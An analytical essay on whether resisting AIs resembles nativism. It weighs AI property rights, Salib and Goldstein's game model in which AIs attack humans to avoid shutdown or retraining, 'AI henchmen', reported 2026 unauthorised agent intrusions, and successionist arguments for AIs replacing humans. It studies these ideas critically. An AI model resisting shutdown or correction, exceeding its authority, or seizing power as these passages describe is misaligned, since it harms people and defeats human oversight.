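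Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to the leading AI labs, describes the same mechanism in *The case for AI property rights*. His main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take all of it, and would easily win a war if the Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He also cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of factories and grain from 1918, after which, he says, industrial output fell by 80%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures may not have caused all of the fall.

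In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2026) objected that Alaskans and other Americans are in similar positions, while humans in Assadi's future produce nothing and AIs do all the work. The AIs could agree to take property only from those who are useless, so no working AI would have to worry about losing its own. Assadi replied that each type of AI will probably become obsolete too and then live on its savings, as humans will. An AI that expects this should not want a rule that lets others rob the useless. Assadi also asked why humans couldn't upgrade themselves if AIs can avoid obsolescence that way. Filan thought upgrading would be much easier for a machine, because its developers can inspect all of its neurons and record everything it learned from.

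The weak point in Assadi's reply is that AIs could choose a different rule. They could rob humans for being human, which would not threaten obsolete AIs. Assadi says that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and he expects coalitions to include both humans and AIs. But people have often confiscated property from one visible group without endangering their own. California took the right to own farmland from Japanese immigrants, and its white farmers went on buying and selling farms. Assadi discusses President Andrew Jackson's expulsion of the Cherokees, who had treaties with the United States. He argues that it hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting American offers. That may be true, but the expulsion did not make white Americans' own property insecure, and fear for their own property is supposed to restrain the AIs.

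He accepts that the mechanism would fail if a single AI raced ahead of everyone else, and puts the chance of the runaway software improvement that could cause this at 5–10%. He also thinks AIs would be more likely to rob us if a separate, extremely powerful AI society met ours suddenly, as British settlers met the Tasmanians, than if AIs joined mixed organisations over many years.

Even if the mechanism works, it only secures trade. Grace objected that a partner who wants what you want is much better than one who merely trades with you. She asked readers to compare trading with the world economy to having a world economy that wanted above all to please them. An important difference between AIs and immigrants is that developers have at least some control over what an AI wants. A country cannot decide what its immigrants want, so it makes sense to settle for law and trade.

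Grace still agreed with Hanson that law deserves more attention. Nobody can easily check the values of a mind smarter than their own, and most people would have to trust whoever built it. She noted that companies pose the same problem. An inspector can find out whether a firm gives its workers toilet breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everybody's values. But she thought an AI's values might matter most if it were the first and so powerful that nobody except its programmer had any say.

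### A game about striking first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein try to show mathematically that giving AIs legal rights would make peace more attractive to both humans and AIs. Their argument requires AIs to pursue their own goals, reason strategically and respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

Salib and Goldstein begin with present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can expect this and so has a reason to resist. Each side can attack or ignore the other, and a human "attack" includes switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are below, with the AIs' first in each pair.

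| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever the humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same holds for the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

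Giving AIs a right not to be deleted is a fragile way to avoid war. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the law requires humans to leave obedient AIs 1,500 of the 5,000 that exploitation yields, and lets humans keep the other 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000 to them, and the humans prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone, which would give the humans 3,000. But if exploitation yielded only 3,999, the humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that required them to give up so much.

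Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. It needs the right to own property, or anybody could take its earnings. It also needs the right to sue people who damage it, or they could force bargains on it by threatening damage. Humans and AIs could make many small deals that courts can enforce, but they could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to hear the case.

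In the model, each deal earns each side 3, and the two sides can keep making deals indefinitely unless one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack.

This result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency of people, and perhaps AIs, to care less about later gains, and say that including it would only increase the number of rounds needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals adds up to 3,000 and never reaches 5,000. Peace is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. With one deal a day, that allows for a discount of about 20% a year, but with one a week, only about 3%. The numbers are illustrative, so this does not refute the argument, but trade has to be frequent or valuable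 enough to outweigh impatience.

Trade also keeps the peace only if neither side knows which deal will be the last. In a final round, neither side has any later trade to lose, so each does better by striking. Expecting this, each has a reason to strike a round earlier. An AI that could predict when human work would become useless to it would know roughly when the last round would come.

Salib and Goldstein therefore have to argue that human labour could stay useful for a long time. They use the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. Spending half an hour on her own tax return would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers even if it could do the work better itself, because people do not run on chips. If the AI were short of energy, the argument would fail,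 because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. A commenter in *AI rights for human safety*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, expects humans eventually to have no advantage in anything, because new hardware would do each job for less than a person needs to survive, perhaps within 10 to 30 years. In that case Assadi's mechanism would be the only one left, since it does not require AIs to want human labour.

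The model makes other large assumptions. It treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, which assumes the clean division that Grace warned about. It also assumes that attacking is better than being attacked, and that AIs are strong enough to have a chance of winning but not to win with little loss. Even after AIs get rights, war remains possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AIs are weak, to show that humans mean to cooperate. They admit that rights could also make things worse, by giving a moderately strong AI the money to become an overwhelmingly strong one.

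Salib and Goldstein also compare AIs to foreigners. American courts enforce the contracts of noncitizens, who cannot vote in many elections, and governments rarely tax them into ruin, because everyone would lose the benefit of trading with them. AIs might live among us on similar terms. But Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to reproduce, since they can copy themselves in moments, and the right to improve themselves. They also suggest forbidding AIs to invest in political influence. A country that forbade its foreign residents to have children or go to school would be monstrous. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have many of the rights that foreigners have, but even they do not think AIs are enough like foreigners to have all of them.

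### Whose law?

Hanson's AIs obey the law, but the law can change. The town's accounting firm might obey every law and spend part of its profits lobbying for new ones. It could get a rule that favours its business without voting or persuading voters. In Assadi's example, the other states would take Alaska's property by constitutional amendment, so the theft would be legal.

Grace saw this problem, and wrote that if politicians made it legal to steal from Lebanese people, that would count as breaking the law in the sense she meant. An AI can be law-abiding in two senses. It can obey current statutes, or it can keep the commitment not to gang up on a minority. Human retirees need AIs to be law-abiding in the second sense. A firm that lobbied for a tax on "idle" land, for example, would be law-abiding only in the first sense, because the tax might slowly transfer gardens and parks to firms that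 would use them more productively.

Enforcement raises the same difficulty. On Grace's account, law holds as long as those with most of the group's power support it. Once AIs have most of the power, human property is safe only if enough of them are willing to defend it. One of Hanson's readers replied that markets have been fair only where something stopped the powerful from cheating. He thought many competing AIs might stop one another, but nothing would stop a single dominant AI. Like the old fears about Catholic and Jewish immigrants, this worry needs evidence about numbers and influence before it can count against AIs.

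In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design AI agents to obey the law. They propose that the law should impose duties directly on the agents, without making them legal persons, and, for high-risk uses such as government, require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. They worry most about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their owners loyally and treat the law only as a source of risk, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. They note that a loyal agent does not follow the law by default, and that there may be a market for henchmen.

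O'Keefe and colleagues do not want agents to obey every law, and they are unsure which laws their proposal should cover beyond central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law. Agents would also sometimes have to take actions that might turn out to be illegal, as human managers do.

Hanson's law-abiding AIs, whether they work for themselves or for their owners, respect our property because it pays, and would stop if it no longer did. Many people obey the law partly because they respect it, and we count on that in immigrants as much as in natives. O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs to have a similar respect, a strong motivation to obey the law for its own sake. But that motivation is a value, so their proposal requires developers to control at least one of an AI's values, which is the sort of control Hanson hoped we could do without.

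### AIs that break the law, and AIs that keep it

In 2026 companies and news agencies disclosed that AI agents had acted without authorisation, including in the intrusions by OpenAI's models that EFE mentioned in September. These incidents show that a developer cannot take its agents' obedience for granted, but they do not test Hanson's mechanism because the agents had no wages or property to lose.

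This evidence justifies precautions against particular AIs. The town could require the accounting firm to pass tests, keep records that an auditor can read, and insure its clients against theft. It could refuse a licence until the firm complied. These measures are no more nativist than checking a new doctor's qualifications, provided the town would relax them if the firm behaved well.

Blaming a law-abiding immigrant for her compatriots' crimes is a familiar kind of nativism, and a resident who blames the firm for what some other AI did may be making the same mistake. Whether he is depends on which AI the firm uses. If it runs the same model that broke into somebody's computers, the break-in is good evidence about what the firm's agents might do, because copies of a model have the same training. One Canadian's crime, by contrast, is almost no evidence about what another Canadian will do.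 If the firm uses a different model from a different developer, the break-in is weaker evidence.

Some objections to the firm would remain even if it never broke a law. Suppose it buys the farmland around the town at the asking price and builds data centres there. Food prices rise. Residents who owned land become rich, but some renters who have lost their jobs can no longer afford to stay, or even to eat properly. Hanson could say that they should have saved or bought insurance, but only some of them had anything to save. The renters would object equally to a human buyer, so their complaint is not about outsiders, and they could reasonably ask the council to tax the firm or limit how much farmland anyone may buy.

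## Are AIs our descendants?

Unlike foreigners, AIs come from us. People build them, and the most capable ones learned to write and reason from an enormous amount of human text. Some writers who welcome AIs therefore make a second charge, that resisting law-abiding AIs is like turning on your own children because they have grown up strange.

Accusing people who resist AIs of wronging their own descendants is in some ways more serious than accusing them of nativism, since most people think they owe more to their children than to foreigners. The comparison to descendants also changes what counts as a loss. Old families may feel pushed out if newcomers end up owning the town, but people expect their children to own it one day.

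### Moravec's mind children

The idea that AIs are our descendants got its name from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He describes a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec argues that humans inherit both genes and a growing body of culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living people to carry it on, but he says that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, it will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA will be "out of a job". The title of Leithauser's (1989) review of the book for *The New Yorker*, *No Loyalty to DNA*, comes from a remark Moravec made about himself.

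Moravec did not think this should upset anyone. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of him for *Wired*, he said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would not mean our extinction, just as a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of the adults. He also expected them to keep many of our priorities, because they would develop from our programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA.

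But parents die of old age whether or not they have children, and the children are human too. A generation that left only machines behind would be the last human generation. Leithauser worried that something would be lost even if people survived by moving their minds into machines. He wrote that we can appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* across the centuries because we share their authors' helplessness in the face of death, and he thought much of what we revere would "suffer in translation" for beings who do not die.

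Although Moravec called robots our children, he wanted to restrict them on Earth far more than any country restricts its immigrants. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he imagines fully automated companies that pay heavy taxes, which fund a pension for every human, if necessary from birth. The companies obey laws that humans write into their software, and they never vote. He saw little wrong with keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving. Superintelligence could grow freely only in space, and a human who wanted to become a robot would have to give up her legal standing and leave the planet. Even so, he told Platt that the free machines in space would eventually want the Earth, and that humanity would not last long after that.

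### Hanson takes the word literally

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an August 2023 essay in Quillette, Robin Hanson borrowed Moravec's phrase and argued that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines your "genes" as whatever in you codes for your behaviour and that of your descendants. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he thinks that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been cultural. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy, and AIs will pass these on to the AIs they help to build, so Hanson concludes that AIs will carry our genes.

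Hanson says that our evolved fear of strangers makes sense towards rivals who already live alongside us, but that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones. He therefore calls turning that fear on our descendants "a huge evolutionary mistake".

He illustrates this with space settlers. Imagine someone who argues that the people of Earth are dominant now, but space is so much bigger that settlers would one day dominate and might kill everyone on Earth, so nobody should leave. Hanson thinks this is plainly a mistake. Once both groups exist, it may make sense for each to promote its own side, but before anyone has left there are no sides. The people now on Earth will be the ancestors of both those who stay and those who leave, and have no general reason to prefer one group to the other.

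Hanson is right about the settlers. Any family might have a child who goes to space, so few people today could say which side their grandchildren would be on. However, he adds in brackets that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be less well suited to space. With AI, nearly everybody is in that position, because nobody's grandchildren will be born as AIs. A grandmother can foresee that her grandchildren will share the world with AIs and may be their rivals in Hanson's sense. She can take her grandchildren's side in advance without making a mistake about evolution.

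A person can object to creating AI competitors before any exist, just as a shopkeeper may object to her landlord's plan to fit out the shop next door for a competitor. As long as the AIs have not been built, objecting to their creation injures none of them.

### Fear of the future

Hanson suspects that people's real fear is of the distant future, not of machines. In a 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he says that in four decades among futurists he has noticed that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future, but quickly become deeply uncomfortable when somebody describes a distant one in plausible detail. They usually reassure themselves that it is all science fiction, which systems like ChatGPT have made harder to believe.

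He then argues that the future would have been alarming even without AI. He makes three assumptions.

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. In the next century or so, technology and the economy will probably come to change more than fifty times as fast.

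So our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and behaviour very different from ours. Hanson calls them "unaligned", the word AI researchers use for an AI whose aims don't match what people want from it. If change were fifty times faster than it is now, twenty years would bring as much of it as a thousand years do today, and a mother might find her grown son at least as foreign as we would find someone from the eleventh century. The young would also live alongside the old and be more powerful than them.

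Hanson had been making this case for over a decade. In 2012 he commented on "Intelligence Explosion", a paper in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon worry about machines that surpass us and may destroy what we value. He replaced their words for machines with "descendants" in one passage and thought the concern was almost unchanged. He thought they were describing an ancient conflict between generations, which gets worse as change speeds up. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. He called trying to guarantee success "value totalitarianism", by analogy with governments that control everything to prevent political change, but admitted that it deserved to be among the options.

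Hanson's latest version of the argument, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). As Hanson paraphrases them, they argue that how a mind was trained is a poor guide to what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson objects that this reasoning would count against any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones. When people told him that AIs might change faster, he replied that human culture should soon change quickly too. He also doubted that change should be measured by clock time rather than by how much the creatures involved live through.

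Most people who replied to Hanson on Twitter in 2023 said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans, because humans must still share more of what we value. Hanson complained that they could not say much about why, but a reader of Overcoming Bias offered a reason. The reader doubted that anything in his outlook was inventive enough not to be somehow innate, so he was fairly confident that his children would not seem monstrous to him, though less so about later generations. Machine values have no such "DNA clamps". This seems to me the natural reply. Eleventh-century parents loved their babies, feared death and resented insults, and we easily recognise these feelings in their writing after a thousand years of cultural change. Hanson's second assumption concerns change within those innate limits and does not cover minds that never had them. Whether AIs that learn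 from human writing end up within similar limits is an empirical question.

Hanson's third assumption is supposed to hold "even ignoring AI", but it is hard to see what else could make the economy change fifty times as fast when it takes twenty years to raise and train a worker. Hanson has an answer in "ems", the computer emulations of particular human brains that he describes in his book *The Age of Em*. But ems would start out with human values, as the forum member who republished Hanson's 2012 comment pointed out. He thought the comment was a sensible criticism of anyone terrified of ems but a poor one of people worried about other AIs, because somebody has to work out how to give those AIs good values. If only AI could speed up the world so much, there would be much less drift in a future without AI than Hanson predicts, and our grandchildren would look less alarming compared with the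 machines.

Hanson asks anyone who relies on this difference how sure they are that human descendants would be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations. History is somewhat reassuring, since grown children have always been stronger than their elderly parents and hardly any have killed them. But none of those families went through a thousand years' worth of change in twenty years.

### Welcoming successors

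Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to succeed humans as the world's leading agents. Its most eminent defender is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Rifat's summary in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton said in a 2023 talk that we might sometimes treat AIs more as citizens than as tools, and that humans should not resist AIs' rise because we are not the final or ultimate beings.

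Sutton explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and that they will not stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession, either to AIs or to humans who have augmented themselves, is inevitable.

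The last step is doubtful, at least among humans, since the smartest people do not run the world. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay about Hanson observes that smart people could in principle band together and defeat everybody else, but they don't think of themselves as a group and have little to gain from it. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter, as it did between humans and chimpanzees. But even if succession were certain, that would not make it welcome, just as people still try to postpone death although it is certain.

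Sutton has a separate argument for welcoming the transition to AI. He says that humans, animals and plants replicate, and that we can make children without understanding how their minds work, whereas we understand designed minds and can therefore change them. He ranks this transition with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life, and thinks we should be proud of it. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to decide that they are not us and be horrified.

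If regarding AIs as our children is a choice, though, someone who declines has not made a mistake. Hanson's charge that she is hostile to her own offspring requires AIs to be her kin in fact. Sutton's remark that people should avoid feeling entitled because "we are here first" does not require this, but it is closer to what one might tell a town's old families about immigrants.

Patel pointed out that Nazis were human, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis we would worry about handing them power. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who holds power, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children. Parents should not plan a child's career, he said, but they do try to make the child honest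 and unwilling to do harm. Sutton wondered whether there were universal values to teach, but accepted the idea of general principles and added that change ought to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

That condition is harder to meet than it looks. The accounting firm's clients chose it freely, but the eight accountants who went out of business had no say. Patel's comparison also undermines the charge it was meant to soften. If AIs are our children, we have a duty to bring them up well, and people who want to control AI values say they are trying to do roughly that.

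Sutton's plans for AI are also in tension with Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports from his MIT lecture that he wants to design an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns from its own experience. He considers large language models a dead end for superintelligence, partly because they rely on human knowledge. But they are our descendants in Hanson's sense because they inherit that knowledge, and Sutton's agent would start without it. It might pick up our culture by living among us, as an adopted child does, or it might learn mostly from other machines.

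In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is willing to hand over the future to AIs under some conditions. The post starts with a 2015 quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander can imagine siding with Page if robots and cyborgs colonise the galaxy, remember us fondly, and have hopes, monuments and political squabbles of their own, or with Musk if an AI that wants only paperclips kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects an outcome between these two.

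He would want a successor to be conscious, since he thinks losing consciousness forever might mean losing everything of value. He would also want it to consist of distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy for their own sake. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would study physics because physics is useful, but it might have no use for music, which he thinks owes a lot to accidents of the human brain.

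Alexander doubts that we can avoid the question by merging with AIs. People don't merge with a tool just because they can: surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

He would still be uneasy if a successor with every good trait took over by force. He imagines a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. He compares the humans to Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out, and thinks it would be very strange to call those Native Americans racist. He thinks rights to life, liberty and property settle the question.

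Alexander's list does not include descent. An alien civilisation might have all the traits he wants, and an AI trained on human writing might have none of them. Lawful AI competitors would pass his test about force, but he thinks the kind of AI he would trust with the future "won't appear by default". Someone can therefore be a successionist in principle and still resist the AIs that companies are likely to build.

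### Carlsmith's reconstruction

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the dangers of AI seriously, tries to state exactly what Hanson is accusing people of. He reconstructs the argument as follows.

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
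2. Neither belief is true.
3. So the greater fear is best understood as arbitrary partiality toward one's own group.

Even if the first two steps are correct, the third needs more support. People can be wrong about AIs without being biased, as they can be wrong about the weather. Hanson has to show that the evidence against their fears is so strong that only bias explains why the fears persist. A follower of Bernard Williams would also deny that partiality toward humans is arbitrary.

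Carlsmith adds that the people Hanson has in mind are generally happy to care about AIs that can feel, even though they are made of silicon. Fear of difference is also not always a vice. If the difference between you and Bob is that he likes to murder, it is reasonable to protect your babies when he gains power.

Carlsmith mainly disputes the second step, which Hanson supports with two arguments. One is that AIs will be more like us than people fear, because developers will design them to fill human roles and the law will restrain them too. Carlsmith finds this under-argued. An AI could fit into the human economy without having human values, and he too thinks Hanson relies too much on the law to restrain AIs once they have most of the hard power.

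Hanson also argues from the drift of human values, and Carlsmith is more sympathetic to this argument. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates the drift, and that the ancient Greeks, if they thought it over, would be less horrified by us than Hanson supposes. But if Hanson is right that, even without AI, our descendants would come to have values that made their world worthless to us, Carlsmith says that anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over human values, not less control over AIs.

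The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, for one, accepts something like this. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that the future must remain recognisably human for us to value it, and he treats this as a basic moral principle. He objects to any civilisation that departs too far from present-day humans, so a planet-sized mind would trouble him whatever its ancestry. Hanson may find this stifling, but he can't say that Hoel treats humans and AIs inconsistently.

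Hanson likes to ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we had not changed their values. He would ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, and he thinks they might be. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree, and then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He thinks the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and Carlsmith asks why we should then want to follow their example.

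Carlsmith still feels some discomfort about controlling the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to connect it with controlling the values of AIs. I think much of the difference between the two cases lies in the means of control. Parents and schools can teach a child but can't directly set her values, and a state that tried to would have to do terrible things to people who already exist. A developer can decide what an AI will value before the AI exists to object. Carlsmith compares this to diverting a boulder so that it creates one person rather than another, without brainwashing either. But he notes that current AI training repeatedly alters an existing system rather than really creating a mind from scratch. If such a system has moral status, the worry about brainwashing is much more serious.

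### Whose descendants?

In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson replies to people who call his use of "descendants" a crazy metaphor. He says it is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. When things tend to cause similar things with the same tendency, the later ones are descendants of the earlier ones. If you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop. A novel you write is also your descendant, and so are later authors who imitate it.

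Because "descendant" here covers even pebbles, the word can't show by itself that we owe AIs anything, and Hanson does not claim that it can. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely in many possible futures. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these standards. But his opponents mainly fear that AIs will harm our other descendants, and calling AIs descendants does not help settle that dispute.

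A blogger who writes about cultural evolution accepts much of Hanson's theory but rejects his conclusion. In On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he argues that Hanson conflates several kinds of inheritance. Humans carry DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, each passed on separately. He expects AIs to inherit our ideas but probably not our DNA, so he thinks people who protest are making no evolutionary mistake. He describes their protest as "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage". He adds that Hanson's definition would count even the bacteria we excrete as descendants.

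Hanson himself seems to switch between biological and cultural descent. The same blogger quotes him as saying that fertility is the clearest proof that culture has drifted in a biologically maladaptive direction. Fertility measures only biological descent, but a childless professor with many students has done very well if we count the people who inherit their ideas as descendants.

Even if inheriting culture is enough, it isn't obvious whose culture an AI inherits. Readers raised this in comments on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post "Defy Your Neck Hairs", where he argued against trusting our instinctive wariness of things that are different. One asked how people would feel if a single family, from another ethnicity and culture, were going to be the ancestors of everyone on Earth, and thought AIs would similarly be the descendants of very few of us. A handful of companies make the leading AIs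 and decide what to train them on and how they should behave.

Hanson could reply that companies train AIs on everybody's writing. Suppose a retired accountant wrote a million words of tax advice online, and a model learned from ten trillion words. She contributed one part in ten million. On average, a descendant would inherit about that share of her DNA after some 23 generations, or roughly six hundred years. The model probably has much more in common with her than this figure suggests, since it shares her language and a good deal of her common sense. But an immigrant who learned English from her articles also has much in common with her. Hanson accepts that people whose behaviour we influence are our cultural descendants, so many foreigners are already our descendants. The descendant version of the charge then adds little to the foreigner version, because being a descendant in this sense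 doesn't entitle anyone to what we owe our children.

This accountant might be one of the eight whom the town's firm put out of business, and her son might have hoped to take over her practice. Telling her that the firm's AI is her descendant too would then be an odd way to comfort her.

Several of Hanson's readers questioned whether natural selection favours what he says it does. One imagined a group of animals that adopt and raise infants chosen at random from their whole species. They would have many "descendants", but selection would work against them, because they would use their food to raise young that carry other animals' genes. Hanson can rightly answer that among humans the habit of adopting might spread by teaching, but then what selection favours again depends on which lineage we count. Another reader asked whether super-intelligent llamas would be our descendants if people put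 enough resources into engineering and looking after them.

A deeper objection is that a creature that favours its descendants still dies, so selection does not favour the creature itself. It may favour the creature's genes, but an AI does not carry those, and the reader asked why a dead creature should care whether the AI does well. Hanson wrote as if we had a reason to do whatever selection favours, but few people live that way. Couples use contraception without feeling they have made a mistake, and few men donate sperm, though it would be a very easy way to have more descendants. People love their children for who they are and because they raised them. Selection helps to explain this love, but it gives us no reason to extend it to whatever fits a definition of "descendant".

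Hanson may care about adaptation for its own sake. On the podcast The Trajectory, he has warned that humanity is losing the ability to adapt that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace our world order. But that is a reason to want a successor that lasts, and a stranger might outlast a descendant.

Our instincts may also be more discriminating than Hanson allows. One of his readers pointed out that evolution gave us instincts against predators, parasites and hostile tribes. It would be wrong to treat AIs as enemies if they behaved like devoted great-great-grandchildren, but right if they behaved like parasites. The reader thought such devotion very unlikely. In the same post, Hanson described AIs as "quite young, impressionable, and vulnerable", and no more troublesome than other children, which is as much a prediction about their behaviour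 as a claim about kinship.

AIs' good behaviour may depend on keeping them under control. In a passage quoted in a comment on Hanson's 2025 post, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AIs with dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and most select for friendliness and against aggression. Developers and customers likewise decide which AIs survive, and they want cooperative ones. *The Selfish Machine*, a related paper, warns that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another. Yet the subtitle of Hanson's Quillette essay says that we must free our artificial descendants to adapt to their new worlds. If Boudry is right, freeing them would end the selection for friendliness, which is our best reason to expect them to be good children.

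## Does fear of AI come from the same source as fear of foreigners?

Hanson's charge of prejudice rests partly on his view that people fear AIs because of instincts that evolved for dealing with strangers, and that the fear is therefore weak evidence about AIs. This is a debunking argument, which uses the cause of a belief as a reason to trust it less. Someone who realises that she distrusts her new neighbour only because he looks like a film villain should stop treating her distrust as evidence that he is dangerous.

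### Neck hairs

Hanson says that humans seem to be warier of things the more they differ from what is familiar. We distrust creatures unlike us, and we side with those who differ from us less against those who differ more. Something powerful and very strange can frighten us. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Hanson says this "fear-of-difference heuristic" is triggered by the claim that AIs may come to differ greatly from us and grow very capable, perhaps fast. His argument seems to be the following.

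1. People fear AIs mainly because an inherited instinct makes them wary of whatever is strange and powerful.
2. The instinct would make them wary of AIs whether or not AIs were dangerous.
3. So people's fear is poor evidence that AIs are dangerous.

Debunking the fear of AI removes a reason to think AIs are dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are safe. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AIs are dangerous, and then learn that most people fear them. If widespread fear would be 90% likely with dangerous AIs and 60% likely with harmless ones, you should raise your estimate to about 14%. If you then learned that the fear was equally likely either way, you should return to 10%, not go below it.

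In Quillette, Hanson gives a second account of othering that fits the first premise badly. He says that groups present a united front when they anticipate a conflict, or a chance to dominate, and expect to do better by refusing to trade or negotiate. If so, people treat AIs as an out-group because they already expect a conflict with them, so othering cannot explain that expectation.

He also uses othering to explain why people disagree about AI. His best single-factor explanation, also quoted by Carlsmith, is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". If readiness to other is a general trait, people who are hostile to foreigners should tend to be hostile to AIs too. Psychologists have studied a similar question, and their results at first seem to conflict.

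### Worry about machines and hostility to immigrants

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In the seven that use American and European data from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation tended to view immigrants more negatively. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, the link remained after Gamez-Djokic and Waytz adjusted for political ideology and for worry about other threats to jobs, such as inflation, unions and companies that move work overseas. A sample this large can detect even a weak link, so its size does not show that the link is strong.

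Four more studies linked worry about automation to support for stricter immigration policy. People who worried about automation also tended to see immigrants as competitors for money and jobs, and as a threat to the nation's values and identity. In the last study, participants imagined a company that had to lay people off to cut costs. Some read that it would restructure and shrink certain departments, and others read that it would automate many tasks. Participants then decided what percentage of each type of worker to lay off, and those who had read about automation chose to lay off a larger share of the immigrant workers.

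Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) found in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that reminding people of robots made them kinder to other groups of humans. In one experiment, 729 people each played the treasurer of an imaginary future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members shown in photographs. When every member was human, participants gave Black members $4.67 less on average than white members. When about a quarter of the members were robots, the gap fell to $1.29, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between Asian and white members fell from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could easily be due to chance.

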